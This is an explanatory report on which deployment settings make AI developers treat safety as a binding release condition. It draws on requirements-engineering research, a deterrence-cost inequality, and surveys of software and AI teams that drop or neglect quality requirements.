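# Which deployment settings force AI developers to prioritize safety

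## What separates a binding safety requirement from a stated one?

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train general-purpose models, which they sell for many uses, most of them unknown at the time of training. They offer these models to the public and also sell access to deployers, firms that build a model into their own products or use it on other people. One model can therefore have very different deployment settings, meaning combinations of use, buyer, law and possible victims.

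A developer can make a model safer by spending money, staff time or computing power on it, or by delaying its release. Whether the developer still does so near a deadline depends a good deal on whether safety in that setting is only stated in a policy or is a condition the product must meet before it ships.

### Functional and quality requirements

Software engineers write down what they want from a system as requirements. A functional requirement states what the system must do, such as transfer money or answer a question. A quality requirement states how well the system must do it, such as how quickly, reliably or safely. *Are "Non-functional" Requirements really Non-functional?* (Eckhardt, Vogelsang and Méndez Fernández, 2016) gives an example of each. The functional requirement is that a shopper can remove articles from the basket, and the quality requirement is that the system reacts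 to every input within 10 milliseconds. Many engineers call all quality requirements "non-functional", although *Controlled Natural Language for Requirements Specification* (2026), a research review, treats quality requirements, such as safety, security and performance, as only one part of the non-functional category.

Safety is usually classed as a quality of a system rather than a function, because it describes how the system performs its functions. A model that answers questions about medicines performs the same function whether its answers are sound or lethal. ISO/IEC's international standard, *Systems and software engineering* (2023), added safety to its list of product qualities only in its second edition. A summary of the standard, *ISO 25010*, describes safety as the degree to which a product avoids states that endanger human life, health, property or the environment. For AI, a safety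 property is any quality whose absence can harm people, including reliability, resistance to misuse and staying under human control. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines safety similarly, covering both accidents and deliberate misuse.

In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) start from the engineers' definition of safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, where the harm was mostly physical. They find that in discussions of AI the word now also covers systemic injustice, human extinction and milder harms to mental wellbeing, and they stress that safety depends on the context of use. A developer that calls its model safe has promised very little until it says which harm it means, in which use, and how much risk it accepts.

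*Views on Quality Requirements in Academia and Practice* (Vogelsang, Eckhardt and colleagues, 2020) reports that researchers still disagree about where to draw the line between functional and non-functional requirements, and many requirements that companies label "non-functional" in fact describe behavior. Engineers use this overlap to turn "the system must be safe" into functions they can build and test like any others, such as an emergency stop and a fault detector, a practice Puik (2026) describes in *From Taxonomy to Intervention*. But these functions may not cover everything safety requires, so a system can pass every functional test and still be unsafe. For example, a chatbot could refuse every dangerous question on a test list but answer one of them when a user rewords it.

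### Three degrees of commitment

A company *states* a safety property when it only writes the property into a policy or plan. It *plans and funds* the property when it assigns people, computing power and scheduled time to it. The property is a *release condition* when the product cannot ship without meeting it.

Funded safety work can look just like a release condition until achieving the required safety property would delay the launch. Then the manager who granted time for the work can take it back. The engineer Tom Gilb's principle, which Chalmers' teaching page *Adaptation based on Tom Gilb's list* calls "Deadline or die", is that it is pointless to demand a quality if you would always put something else, such as a deadline, ahead of it.

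*Quanteer* (Gilb, 2020) distinguishes three terms that roughly match the three degrees. A "Wish" is something stakeholders desire but may never get, a "Goal" is a commitment, and a "Tolerable" level is the worst that anyone should accept. In a worked security example, 5% of hackers got into an organization's files in the past, the tolerable level is 1%, and next year's goal for the organization's databases is under 0.1%. The match is imperfect because a team that sets its own tolerable level can also relax it, so the level binds only if somebody else holds the team to it.

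Outsiders rarely see a company's internal debate before a launch, but they can look for four signs of a release condition. The first is a threshold that somebody can measure. Among the specifications that Eckhardt and colleagues collected from industry, one for a railway set a minimum mean time between "wrong side" failures, which leave the railway in a dangerous state. Another, for facility management, required an architecture that guarantees "easy and efficient maintainability". A tester can fail a product on the railway requirement, but it is hard to see how anyone could fail one on the maintainability requirement.

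Another sign of a binding requirement is a checker outside the project who has no launch date to meet. The checker often examines a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe. Certified industries scale the evidence to the severity of a failure, in grades called assurance levels. Someone must also have the power to refuse release, since a checker who can only advise leaves the decision with the developer. The developer must also know in advance what it loses if it misses the threshold. Requirements often show some of these signs without the others. For example, a developer that publishes a numerical pass mark, runs the test itself and may waive the result has a threshold but none of the other signs.

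### The developer's choice as an inequality

Take a developer that cares only about profit. Keeping a safety property costs it *c*, for certain. Dropping the property costs it nothing unless somebody detects the absence and penalizes it, which happens with chance *d* and brings a loss *L*. The expected cost of dropping the property is then *d* × *L*, and the developer keeps it when

*c* < *d* × *L*.

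Polinsky and Shavell's 2008 survey of the economics of law enforcement, *Law, Public Enforcement of*, traces this reasoning to Jeremy Bentham in 1789 and to an influential 1968 article by the economist Gary Becker.

Suppose that testing a model's medical answers and fixing the faults costs the developer $4 million, including sales lost during the delay. If the developer skips this work, there is a 5% chance that someone traces a harm to the omission, and the developer then loses $30 million in damages, fines and contracts. The expected loss is 0.05 × $30 million, or $1.5 million, so the developer skips the work. Doubling the penalty to $60 million raises the expected loss to $3 million, which is still less than the work costs. Keeping the penalty at $30 million but raising the chance of detection to 20% makes the expected loss $6 million, so the developer does the work. At that penalty, the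 break-even chance of detection is $4 million / $30 million, or about 13%.

If a regulator examines every such product before sale and rejects those that fail, the chance of detection, *d*, rises close to 1, and the loss, *L*, becomes the whole profit from that market, say $50 million. That far exceeds the $4 million cost, so the developer has a strong reason to comply. A measurable threshold and an outside checker raise *d*, and the power to refuse release makes *L* large and immediate. Publishing the loss in advance matters because, as Polinsky and Shavell point out, people respond to the chance and size of a penalty as they perceive them, rather than to the true values.

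*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same calculation to a company deciding whether to obey a data-protection law. Complying costs 100 million rupees a year. If the company doesn't comply, it has a 15% chance of a breach that the authority punishes, which would bring the legal maximum fine of 2.5 billion rupees and another 1 billion in lost reputation. The expected loss is 525 million rupees, about five times the cost of complying. At those penalties, the company complies as long as the chance of a punished breach stays above 2.9%, which makes the authority's capacity to detect breaches more important than the size of the fine. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) gives an example with a much smaller fine, where a 1% chance of paying €1 million is an expected loss of €10,000, which a firm with billions in profit can ignore.

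In principle, a legislature can make up for a low chance of detection by raising the penalty. Polinsky and Shavell show that a fine equal to the harm divided by the chance of detection restores the right incentive, so an offence caught one time in twenty calls for a fine of twenty times the harm. But no firm can pay more than it owns, and the worst harms would need the largest fines. One way around this is to penalize the dangerous act instead of the accident. In their example, a company stores chemicals in a substandard tank, and the state can fine it either for using the tank or for a spill. The fine for using the tank can be smaller because most bad tanks never leak. Refusing to allow the release of an untested product is a similar measure, since it also doesn't depend on someone being hurt first.

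Test errors in either direction weaken the incentive. Let *d* now be the chance of an investigation, *a* the chance that an investigated developer without the property escapes the penalty, and *b* the chance that one with the property is penalized anyway. Under Polinsky and Shavell's treatment of mistakes, the developer does the work if *c* < (1 − *a* − *b*) × *d* × *L*. If *a* and *b* are both 20%, the $6 million in the example above falls to $3.6 million, and the developer drops the work again.

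The inequality omits several other influences on safety spending. Some managers would pay for safety out of conviction, even without a penalty, though Polinsky and Shavell doubt that moral incentives are enough on their own when the private gain is large. Staff can object, refuse or resign, and replacing them is expensive. Reputation can count as part of *L*, as in the rupee example, but it also matters where no law applies. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that releasing risky models could lose a company its users' trust, which over the long run may be a stronger incentive than short-term competition suggests. Competition discourages safety spending, because each week of extra testing adds to *c* any sales that rivals take in the meantime. The inequality is best used as a baseline. If a developer spends much more than *d* × *L* on a property, it probably has reasons other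 than outside penalties.

### One question in four settings

Suppose a person taking medication for epileptic seizures asks a general-purpose model how quickly to lower the dose, and the model gives a schedule that is too fast. The model and the answer are the same in each row below.

| Setting | Who could suffer harm | Who could refuse release |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat app | The user, or someone in the user's care | The developer itself |
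| Hospital product that needs approval | The patient | The medical regulator; also the hospital, as buyer |
| Bank's staff tool | The employee who asks, or a relative | The bank, as buyer |
| Developer's own laboratory | The researcher who asks; people outside if the fault survives into a released model | The developer's own managers |

Some chat-app cases have already reached court. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in California. They allege that the chatbot in effect practiced medicine without a license when it designed a tapering schedule for the drug that kept their daughter alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Dupré, 2026) also reports on the suit. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI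 claims* covers an earlier case with a similar accusation. These are allegations, and such suits come after the harm. They raise the developer's expected loss without giving anyone outside the company a say over release.

In hospitals, a regulator does have that say. In the United States it is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose authority depends largely on what the seller intends the product for. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* explains that labeling, claims or functions that suggest clinical decision-making can bring even lower-risk software under FDA oversight. The agency revised its guidance on such software in January 2026 to cut regulation, and *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the new texts never specifically mention AI. A developer can therefore sell the same model both as a regulated medical product and as a general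 assistant that happens to answer medical questions.

A bank can decline to buy an AI tool, but it probably wants help with documents and client records, so it has little reason to test the tool's advice about epilepsy drugs. When a developer uses a model in its own laboratory, there is no customer who can refuse to buy it. Wrong answers about drugs matter least there, because researchers testing a model expect mistakes. The concern is more often whether a model with access to the company's own systems stays under human control, and the company's managers are judging their own project.

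### Harm to the buyer and harm to third parties

Market pressure favors a safety property only when buyers can see it fail. If the bank's tool invents figures, the bank's staff notice, complain and perhaps switch to a rival, so the developer has a commercial reason to make the tool reliable. The chat-app user in the example wants a correct dose but cannot easily tell that this one is wrong.

A developer may have too little reason to act even on visible failures. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice about cancelled bookings. The agencies bear the cost of such accidents, and the developer gains from safer AI only through the access fees it can negotiate. In the model, competition generally pushes the agencies to invest more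 in safety than would maximize the industry's joint profit, while the developer may invest too little because it does not collect the full value of its work. The result is limited to lower-impact errors and excludes catastrophes.

Other properties protect third parties, people who are neither the seller nor the buyer. Resistance to misuse is the clearest example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes people using AI to make sexual images of others without their consent. Such an image harms the victim, but the customer gets what he wanted and would consider the product worse if a safeguard blocked it. The same report notes that firms have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source. Each of these features lowers *d* in the inequality. Polinsky and Shavell similarly argue that private lawsuits work when victims know who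 injured them, but that society may need public investigators when they don't.

The hospital patient is also a third party, since the hospital is the buyer, but a regulator can refuse the product on the patient's behalf before any harm occurs. No regulator can block the sale on behalf of the person in the unwanted picture, who has to find out who made the image, and with which model, before they can sue.

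## What happens to quality requirements in ordinary software projects?

Most software goes on sale without outside approval, so the company that makes it decides how much work to put into safety, reliability and other qualities. Since the early 2000s, researchers have asked engineers and managers what they do with quality requirements in such projects. They usually say that everyone agrees the requirements matter, but that teams write down only some, test fewer and drop others when time runs short. A few projects and industries seem to do much better.

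Most of these researchers asked about quality requirements as a group, and safety was one of many. Their results apply to safety only where teams treat it like the other requirements.

### What teams write down and test

Borg and colleagues (2003) interviewed 14 professionals at two Swedish organizations, one in telecommunications and the other in meteorology. According to the summary in *Non-functional Requirements in Software Architecture Practice* (Ameller, Ayala and colleagues, 2012), both organizations knew quality requirements were important but still concentrated on functions. The quality requirements were vague, which made testing them slow or even impossible. One organization took most of its requirements directly from customers and end users, while the other rarely heard from end users. Yet they had much the same problems, so talking to users was apparently not enough. Borg's later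 thesis, *Contributions to management and validation of non-functional requirements*, adds that power structures inside an organization strongly influence the quality of its software.

Ameller and colleagues interviewed 13 software architects, the people who make a project's main design and technology decisions, at 12 organizations in Spain. Each architect described one project, such as an online shop for motorcycle parts or a logistics system for a fast-food chain. Ten of the 13 had set the quality requirements themselves, without the client. Nine had not written any down. Eleven said the finished system met all its quality requirements, but only eight described any testing, and none of them had tested more than three kinds of quality. Nobody mentioned testing security, although two took it for granted that any system must be secure.

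One architect said, "We wait for the client to complain." Another architect's client never said that web pages must load within two seconds, but complained when they didn't. Waiting for complaints takes little effort and works for slow pages, which annoy people and are easy to fix. It is a bad way to find safety faults because the first person to complain may already have been harmed.

The researchers recruited the 13 architects from their own network. Most worked at small and medium-sized companies, and nearly all the projects were non-critical. The architects also chose which project to describe, and Ameller and colleagues concede that some may have picked their most successful one. If so, ordinary practice is probably worse than these figures suggest.

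Other surveys suggest that documentation is more common. *On the Distinction of Functional and Quality Requirements in Practice* (Eckhardt, Vogelsang and Méndez Fernández, 2016) found that 88% of practitioners document quality requirements, according to Vogelsang and colleagues, who drew on the same questionnaire. But a practitioner can truthfully answer yes after writing down a single requirement, while Ameller and colleagues asked for the details of one project.

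The quality requirements that companies document depend on the kind of system. Eckhardt and colleagues classified 346 quality requirements from 11 specifications at five companies. Most requirements for business information systems concerned security or functionality, while most for embedded systems (software that runs inside a machine or device) concerned reliability. This summary comes from *A study on reported under-documented non-functional requirements* (Scott, Robiolo and colleagues, 2025).

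### The aerospace exception

Only one of the 13 Spanish architects named the safety of people as a quality that mattered to the design. That architect's team of about ten had spent 15 years building and maintaining a geographic information system for managing launch bases. The client, an aerospace systems department, supplied well-defined quality requirements, and the architect added others from experience. Every requirement had to be clear and verifiable. The team used special templates, risk models and failure trees, which are diagrams of how smaller faults can combine into a serious failure. It also checked the system's reliability with statistical analysis and simulation. None of the other architects interviewed used formal techniques of this kind.

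Two more architects had clients, a bank and a software company, that took the lead on quality requirements. Neither architect documented the requirements, and the software company's architect recalled receiving detailed models of the functions with nothing about qualities. A client's involvement therefore did not guarantee careful work. This is more surprising for the bank, because Ameller and colleagues class banking as a critical domain alongside aerospace. However, the bank's system handled accounting, so a failure could cost money but was unlikely to injure anyone.

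The findings led to an exchange with Frank Buschmann, in the 2012 magazine column *Architecture Quality Revisited*, about how far they apply outside such projects. A member of Ameller's team describes the discussion on the blog Modeling Languages. One reflection there is that customers define a quality more carefully the more it matters to them, which fits the aerospace client well.

### Eleven Swedish makers of embedded systems

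The most detailed figures come from Sweden. For *Quality Requirements in Industrial Practice* (2012), Berntsson Svensson, Gorschek and colleagues interviewed a product manager and a project leader from the same project at each of 11 companies. The product manager decides what the product should offer over the long term, and the project leader runs its development. All 11 companies made embedded systems for a market rather than for one client. Six sold mainly to other businesses and five to consumers.

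Each interviewee ranked the five qualities that mattered most for the product, out of 23 types. First place earned five points, second place four, and so on. The table shows the results and other figures from the interviews. Except for the two worst-case averages, the averages and medians for dropped requirements were calculated for this report from the companies' individual answers.

| | Business sellers | Consumer sellers |
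|---|---|---|
| Top three qualities, with points | Safety 25, performance 24, reliability 22 | Usability 39, performance 21, stability 11 |
| Planned quality requirements dropped, ordinary case (average) | about 19% | about 18% |
| Planned quality requirements dropped, worst case (average) | 41% | 31% |
| Planned quality requirements dropped, worst case (median) | 20% | 20% |
| Error in cost estimates, ordinary case (average) | 35% | 31% |
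| Error in cost estimates, worst case (average) | 115% | 55% |
| Interviewees who said quality requirements always have numbers | 33% | 40% |

Safety mattered more to companies selling to businesses than to those selling to consumers, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.01). Several interviewees attributed this to their customers being industrial partners. One added that the company had to make sure its product did not harm people, materials or the environment. On the consumer side, an interviewee said that a product people could not use would not sell.

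Safety ranked first only narrowly among the business sellers, however. Their 12 interviewees gave it 25 of a possible 60 points, one more than performance. Five first-place votes would be enough to reach 25, so more than half of the interviewees may not have put safety in their top five.

### Why teams drop planned qualities

On average, the companies dropped 19% of their quality requirements before release. They had already specified these requirements and included them in projects, which goes further than stating them in a policy. The researchers' earlier interviews with ten people at five companies gave a figure of 22.5%.

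These percentages are estimates from memory, and the two people in charge of a project sometimes disagreed widely. At one telecommunications company, the product manager thought that 60% of quality requirements were typically dropped, while the project leader said 3%. At a maker of control systems, the product manager estimated 15% and the project leader 50%. The average of about a fifth suggests that dropping requirements is routine, but it shouldn't be treated as a measurement.

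Some of the loss is harmless, because a team that abandons a function no longer needs the quality requirements attached to it, such as a speed requirement for a search feature. For the rest, the interviewees gave three main reasons: poor cost estimates (at six of the 11 companies), a lack of resources (four) and lower priority than functions (four).

Cost estimates for quality requirements go wrong because one requirement can affect nearly the whole system. To estimate the cost of a faster response, an engineer has to consider almost every function that could slow the system down, while for a new button the engineer can look at just the button. Yet all the companies that described their methods estimated functional and quality requirements the same way, usually by asking an expert.

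Underestimating the cost, *c* in the earlier inequality, can lead a team to drop work it had sensibly planned. Suppose a team plans reliability work because it expects the work to cost €100,000 and skipping it to cause an expected loss of €150,000. If the cost turns out 115% higher, which was the average worst-case error among the business sellers, the work costs €215,000 and the team has a financial reason to drop it, even though the danger is unchanged. The team would usually still do the work if it were a condition of release.

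Quality work also tends to come late. Engineers can test a single function as soon as they finish it but can judge some qualities only once the whole system runs. *From Taxonomy to Intervention* lists this system-level validation as one of three ways to safeguard a quality, along with turning it into functions and giving it a budget. Validation at the end comes when the deadline is closest and earlier delays have used up the spare time. One of the Swedish companies gave late testing as a reason for dropping quality requirements, and a project leader said, "if we remove QR [quality requirements] we can deliver on time."

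Teams gave quality requirements lower priority partly out of ignorance. One interviewee said that teams put functions first because they don't know how important a system's quality is. Another said that the qualities most important to the customer are usually the hardest to understand, and that the team drops what it doesn't understand. This is worrying for safety, because a vague requirement may protect against a serious harm. Berntsson Svensson and colleagues conclude that the main problem is that companies leave quality requirements out when they plan the product, so these never become "hard requirements" in the project.

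Few people checked what dropping a requirement would do to the product. At nine of the 11 companies, the product manager said that someone analyzed the consequences, while the project leader on the same project said that nobody did. At five or six companies, the product manager added that the analysis was done only if customers were directly affected. One manager described first asking the customer whether the change was acceptable and, if it wasn't, looking for other requirements to add or remove. This gives some protection to customers who notice the change, but nobody represents bystanders.

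This was easier when requirements had no numbers. Only eight of the 22 interviewees said their company always stated quality requirements in measurable form, and at seven companies the product manager and the project leader disagreed about how often it did. It is hard to see how either could use numbers to stop a release if the two can't agree on whether the project's requirements have any.

### Do business customers protect safety?

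The Swedish rankings suggest that business customers make their suppliers care about safety. But companies selling to businesses typically dropped about as many quality requirements as those selling to consumers, and in the worst case they dropped more, 41% against 31%.

The worst-case gap is weak evidence that business sellers are more careless. It rests on 11 answers from business sellers and seven from consumer sellers, and the researchers report no statistical test of it. Three of the business sellers' answers were 90% or higher, which pulls up their average, but the median was 20% in both groups. If the gap is real, project size may explain some of it. The business sellers ran larger projects, and their worst cost estimates were about twice as far off. Since bad estimates were a leading reason for dropping requirements, the larger projects probably had more to drop when things went wrong.

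Still, business buyers seem to protect particular qualities, and the figures rule out the idea that they protect quality in general. Companies selling to businesses more often dropped qualities that customers could not see, such as maintainability and testability. They also gave up usability more readily than performance. One interviewee explained that a product with bad usability is easier to sell than one with bad performance. Companies selling to consumers more often gave up performance, which they found difficult to estimate.

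Safety may be one of the protected qualities, since the companies selling to businesses ranked it first and tended to drop what they considered unimportant. But Berntsson Svensson and colleagues did not report how often companies dropped each quality, so their figures don't show how many safety requirements survived. Some safety properties are also as hard for a buyer to see as maintainability. A factory that buys a robot can see that it stops when someone presses the emergency button, but can't easily see whether the software would still stop the arm after an unusual combination of faults.

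The study has the usual weaknesses of interviews at a few companies. A contact person at each company chose the interviewees, and the researchers took notes instead of recording the interviews. Other research offers few checks on such results. A review of 84 empirical papers on quality requirements from 1995 to 2019 found that 43 were case studies and none repeated an earlier study.

### Does the industry make a difference?

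Vogelsang and colleagues surveyed practitioners in several industries in February 2016 and had 103 usable answers. They asked how far respondents agreed with 21 claims about quality requirements from the research literature. Respondents widely agreed that teams sometimes ignore quality requirements and often don't give them enough priority. The claim with the strongest support was that the field of application strongly influences which kinds of quality requirement are relevant.

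Most of the survey's respondents agreed that teams focus on functions rather than qualities when they gather requirements, but railway respondents tended to disagree. They also rejected the claim that many quality requirements remain undiscovered, as did respondents from avionics (aircraft electronics). Railway respondents also denied that teams often fail to document quality requirements, that the documents fall out of date, and that teams validate only a few types of quality at the end of a project.

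The paper uses the label G3 for two different claims, which makes these results harder to check. One is that teams sometimes ignore quality requirements, and the other is that many such requirements describe functions. The two claims about gathering and discovering requirements are labeled E1 and E2 throughout.

The size of the railway effect looks astonishing. For the claim that teams focus on functions, the paper gives a factor of 75.8 toward disagreement. For undiscovered requirements the factors are 41.2 for railways and 26.7 for avionics. These numbers come from a statistical model that estimates how each characteristic of a respondent shifts the answer while the others stay the same. If *y* is the answer, from 1 for "strongly agree" to 5 for "strongly disagree", the model has the form

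log [P(*y* ≤ *r*) / P(*y* > *r*)] = *θ*ᵣ + *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + …

The fraction on the left is the odds that a respondent chooses answer *r* or a more favorable one. Each *x* is a characteristic, such as working in railways, and *θ*ᵣ sets the general level of agreement. A coefficient *β* multiplies the odds by e to the power *β*, which is the factor the paper reports. The factor for a sector compares it with a kind of middle group across all sectors.

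The factors are changes in odds, though Vogelsang and colleagues in places describe them as changes in probability. Suppose 60% of the middle group agree with a claim. The odds of agreement are then 60 to 40, or 1.5. Dividing by 75.8 gives odds of about 0.02, so about 2% of railway respondents would agree. With a factor of 30 instead, about 5% would agree. Telling 2% from 5% would take a great many respondents from a sector, and the survey had only a few from railways.

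Small groups can easily produce very large factors. If four people from a sector answer and all disagree, the observed odds of agreement are zero, and a factor of 50 fits the answers almost as well as a factor of 500. Vogelsang and colleagues warn that the few members of such a group may not represent their sector, so a significant result may not reflect a true effect. Railway respondents rejected several claims, but these results don't independently confirm one another because the same few people rejected them all.

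Chance could also have produced some of the sector results. The researchers tested more than thirty coefficients for each of 21 claims and counted a result as significant if it had less than a 5% probability of arising by chance. At that threshold, about thirty results would appear significant even if no characteristic mattered. The paper lists roughly a hundred, so many are probably real, but nobody can tell which ones. The direction of the railway and avionics answers is plausible, but the factors are weak evidence of the size of the difference.

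Other heavily supervised sectors did not follow the same pattern. Healthcare respondents agreed more than others that many quality requirements remain undiscovered. Both healthcare and automotive respondents agreed more than others that teams validate only a few types of quality. The survey did not record whether a respondent's product needed approval, and "healthcare" can cover anything from a heart monitor to appointment-booking software. Respondents also rated the importance of eight qualities, but safety was not one of them.

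Scott and colleagues had far more respondents and found no effect of system type. They used a 2018 survey of requirements engineering with 488 respondents from 43 countries, 390 of whom had answered the relevant questions. For each of eight qualities, including safety, they counted the people who called it important in their project but did not list it among the requirements they documented. The share averaged 22% across the eight qualities. It was highest for reliability and maintainability, at 31%, and lowest for portability, at 11%.

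For safety, the published counts add up to 66 people, or 17% of the sample, who considered it important but did not document it. The share is almost certainly higher among respondents who considered safety important, because the 17% is calculated from the whole sample.

The researchers then compared business information systems, embedded systems and hybrids of the two, and found no significant difference in under-documentation. They also found no significant difference by project size, geographical spread or development method. The result for development method is a little surprising, because Jarzębowicz and Weichbroth (2021) write in *A Qualitative Study on Non-Functional Requirements in Agile Software Development* that agile methods, under which teams build software in small steps, tend to neglect quality requirements.

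"No effect" here means that no difference met a very strict threshold for statistical significance. Scott and colleagues made 40 comparisons, so they required a p-value below 0.125% instead of the usual 5%. A rough calculation from their counts suggests that the differences between the three classes of system would have met the usual threshold for maintainability, where the share ranged from 20% to 38%, but not for safety.

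This result is compatible with the railway answers because the two surveys categorized software differently. A railway signal controller and a washing machine are both embedded systems, but only the signal controller must meet railway safety rules. Scott and colleagues recommend that researchers next study the field of application, which their data did not cover. Their result does weaken the idea that putting software inside a machine is enough to make engineers document the software's qualities.

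Responses to the same survey may help explain why requirements go unwritten. Respondents who had left at least one important quality undocumented ranked unclear or unmeasurable quality requirements as their most relevant problem. The causes they mentioned most often included lack of time, knowledge of the field and customer involvement.

### Regulation, buyers or physical danger

Projects that take safety more seriously may do so because a regulator demands it, because a powerful buyer demands it, or because the product is so obviously dangerous that engineers attend to safety unprompted. These explanations are hard to separate because the conditions often occur together. An aircraft, for example, is dangerous, its buyer is a large company, and a regulator must approve it.

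Physical danger probably makes developers more likely to consider safety. The only Spanish architect who mentioned the safety of people worked on launch bases. Three of the six Swedish companies that sold to businesses made control systems, and none of those that sold to consumers did, so how the companies ranked safety may reflect what they built as much as whom they sold it to. But making a physical product doesn't guarantee that safety comes first, since all 11 companies made devices and the consumer sellers ranked usability first. Safety can also be a concern when the product isn't physical. The launch-base system was an information system, and any danger came from its use. Likewise, a general-purpose AI model can't physically hurt anyone until somebody acts on its output or connects it to equipment.

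The evidence that the buyer matters comes from what people said about their own work. Swedish interviewees said that safety mattered because they sold to industry, and product managers examined a dropped requirement when it would affect customers. The aerospace client in Spain brought its own requirements. A business buyer also has more reason and more ability than a consumer to ask about safety. If an industrial robot injures a worker, the factory that bought it loses production and may have to pay compensation. The factory also employs engineers who can question the supplier.

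Buyers have only limited influence on quality, though. The bank and the software company in Spain took the lead on quality requirements, but their architects still wrote none down. Swedish companies that sold to businesses dropped planned qualities about as often as those that sold to consumers, especially qualities the customer could not see. Buyers seem to influence the qualities they ask about and can check. Their influence does little for people outside the sale, unless harm to those people would also hurt the buyer.

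Regulation could explain the answers from railways and avionics, where certification can stop a product from entering service. However, none of these researchers measured regulation directly, and the healthcare answers count against this explanation. A whole industry also can't be classed simply as regulated or unregulated. Banks like the Spanish one have strict supervisors, but that does not mean anyone must approve their accounting software before use. It may matter more whether someone examines the particular product and the particular quality.

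Regulation may also influence software suppliers through their buyers. A client that must prove to an authority that its equipment is safe has a strong reason to demand verifiable requirements and written evidence from its software supplier. Part of the buyer's apparent concern for safety may therefore come from regulation. To separate the two, researchers would need to compare equally dangerous products that differ only in whether they need approval, or only in who buys them. None of the studies did this.

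Danger seems to explain why engineers name safety as a priority, but the presence of an outsider who can check the evidence seems to better explain why they document and test it. The support for the second claim is thin, consisting of one aerospace architect's description of the whole process and a handful of survey answers from railways and avionics. There is much broader evidence that teams neglect quality requirements when no such outsider exists, from two Swedish interview studies, one Spanish interview study and two international surveys. This evidence includes companies that sincerely considered those requirements important.

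## Do teams building AI products treat safety as a requirement?

Few companies that sell AI products train the model inside them. Most are deployers, which get a model from a supplier or a public website and sometimes adjust it with their own data (fine-tuning). Researchers have asked these teams much the same questions they asked ordinary software teams and got similar results. Nearly everyone says safety matters, but what they do about it varies widely. AI teams also have two extra problems: they often know little about how the supplier made the model, and many of the model's qualities have no agreed measure.

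The measurement problem predates chatbots. *Non-functional Requirements for Machine Learning* (Habibullah and Horkoff, 2021) reports interviews with ten practitioners, most of them in Sweden. All ten said that quality requirements were important to a system's success, but several didn't know the term "non-functional requirement" and needed examples. The chief data scientist at an e-health company said that work on these requirements was "way behind" work on functional ones. A safety expert in the car industry described a stricter method, in which engineers define tests to prove that the system meets each safety requirement, but knew of no way to measure the safety of the machine-learning part.

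### What teams say and what they do

Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed figures in *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*. They interviewed 18 people who build products on existing models, surveyed 86 others, and classified 874 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near-harms. The table combines the results from all three sources. One incident can count under several concerns.

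| Concern | Interviewees who raised it (of 18) | Survey: "very" or "extremely" important | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of fine-tuning data | 7 | 97% | 7.6% |
| Content of the original training data | 5 | 96% | 0.5% |
| Storage and handling of data | 4 | 84% | 3.1% |
| Model leaks private data | 8 | 87% | 2% |
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 13 | 78% | 32.4% |
| Unreliable model | 8 | 87% | 50.3% |
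| Malicious use | 5 | 87% | 27.7% |
| Unintended use or over-reliance | 6 | 81% | 30.9% |

Respondents worried most about data, while most incidents in the database involved the model's behavior or its use. The database probably undercounts data problems, because the public can see a biased answer but not the biased training data that may have caused it. The difference therefore doesn't mean that respondents worried about the wrong things.

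Unintended use is harder to explain this way. Respondents gave it the lowest average importance of the eight concerns, yet it appears in almost a third of incidents, including cases where employers automated layoffs without human review. Respondents also tested their models less often for misuse than for bad behavior.

Survey respondents rated how often they used eight safety practices, from 1 ("I don't do this at all") to 4 ("I prioritise this as a critical task"). The averages ranged from 2.86 for collecting users' feedback about safety to 3.25 for ensuring the quality of datasets. Testing the model's safety averaged 3.07, and keeping clear documentation averaged 2.93. About 13% of respondents never collected safety feedback, although users are the most likely to notice unintended uses.

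The gap between belief and action is moderate. The raw scores aren't comparable because respondents rated importance on a five-point scale and practice on a different one. Roughly converted, the average importance rating is about 85% of the way up its scale, and the average practice rating is about 69%.

The real gap is probably wider, because the survey left out any practice that fewer than half of the interviewees had mentioned. These included studying a model's known risks before choosing it (five of 18) and working out who will use the product and what is sensitive for them (three of 18). Gao and colleagues conclude that teams do too little at this early stage, but the survey cannot confirm this.

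The scores also don't show how thorough the work was. Some teams combined automatic measures with human review, while another tested a model by asking it a few randomly chosen questions. An interviewee from that team said there is "no metric to decide if the model is safe enough." Without such a metric, even a team that tests diligently may have no result that would stop a release.

All these answers are self-reported, and the participants may not be typical. The researchers contacted 667 users of Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Only 17 (2.55%) booked an interview, and 13 turned up. The other five interviewees came from the researchers' own network. The survey respondents came from Prolific, which pays people to answer questionnaires. The researchers screened out 42 of 128 recruits by asking about their experience and projects, but had to rely on what the remaining 86 said about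 themselves. Nearly half of those 86 had only one or two years' experience with deep learning, the technique behind modern AI models. People who volunteer to talk about safety probably care about it more than their colleagues do, and few like to admit neglecting it, so ordinary practice may well be worse than reported.

### Leaving safety to the supplier

Eight of the 18 interviewees relied on their model or tool suppliers for safety, often because they trusted the supplier's reputation. Four relied on the quality of popular models, datasets and software libraries. The survey didn't cover this reliance, so we don't know how common it is.

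Relying on the supplier can be sensible, because a large AI developer employs safety specialists and knows how it trained the model, while a small deployer may have neither the staff nor the access to check it. But the supplier can't test for every use. One of Gao and colleagues' interviewees was building speech recognition for children in rural areas and had to work with local organizations to collect recordings of their accents. A supplier's general tests would probably have missed any failure to recognize these children's speech.

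Deployers also struggle to judge which suppliers to trust. Poor documentation of models and datasets tied with lack of staff as the challenge survey respondents agreed with most. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026) reports that participants at an industry meeting on software security also found it hard to choose trustworthy outside models. To protect their data, they mostly relied on suppliers' promises not to keep it, on isolated computer systems and on legal reviews.

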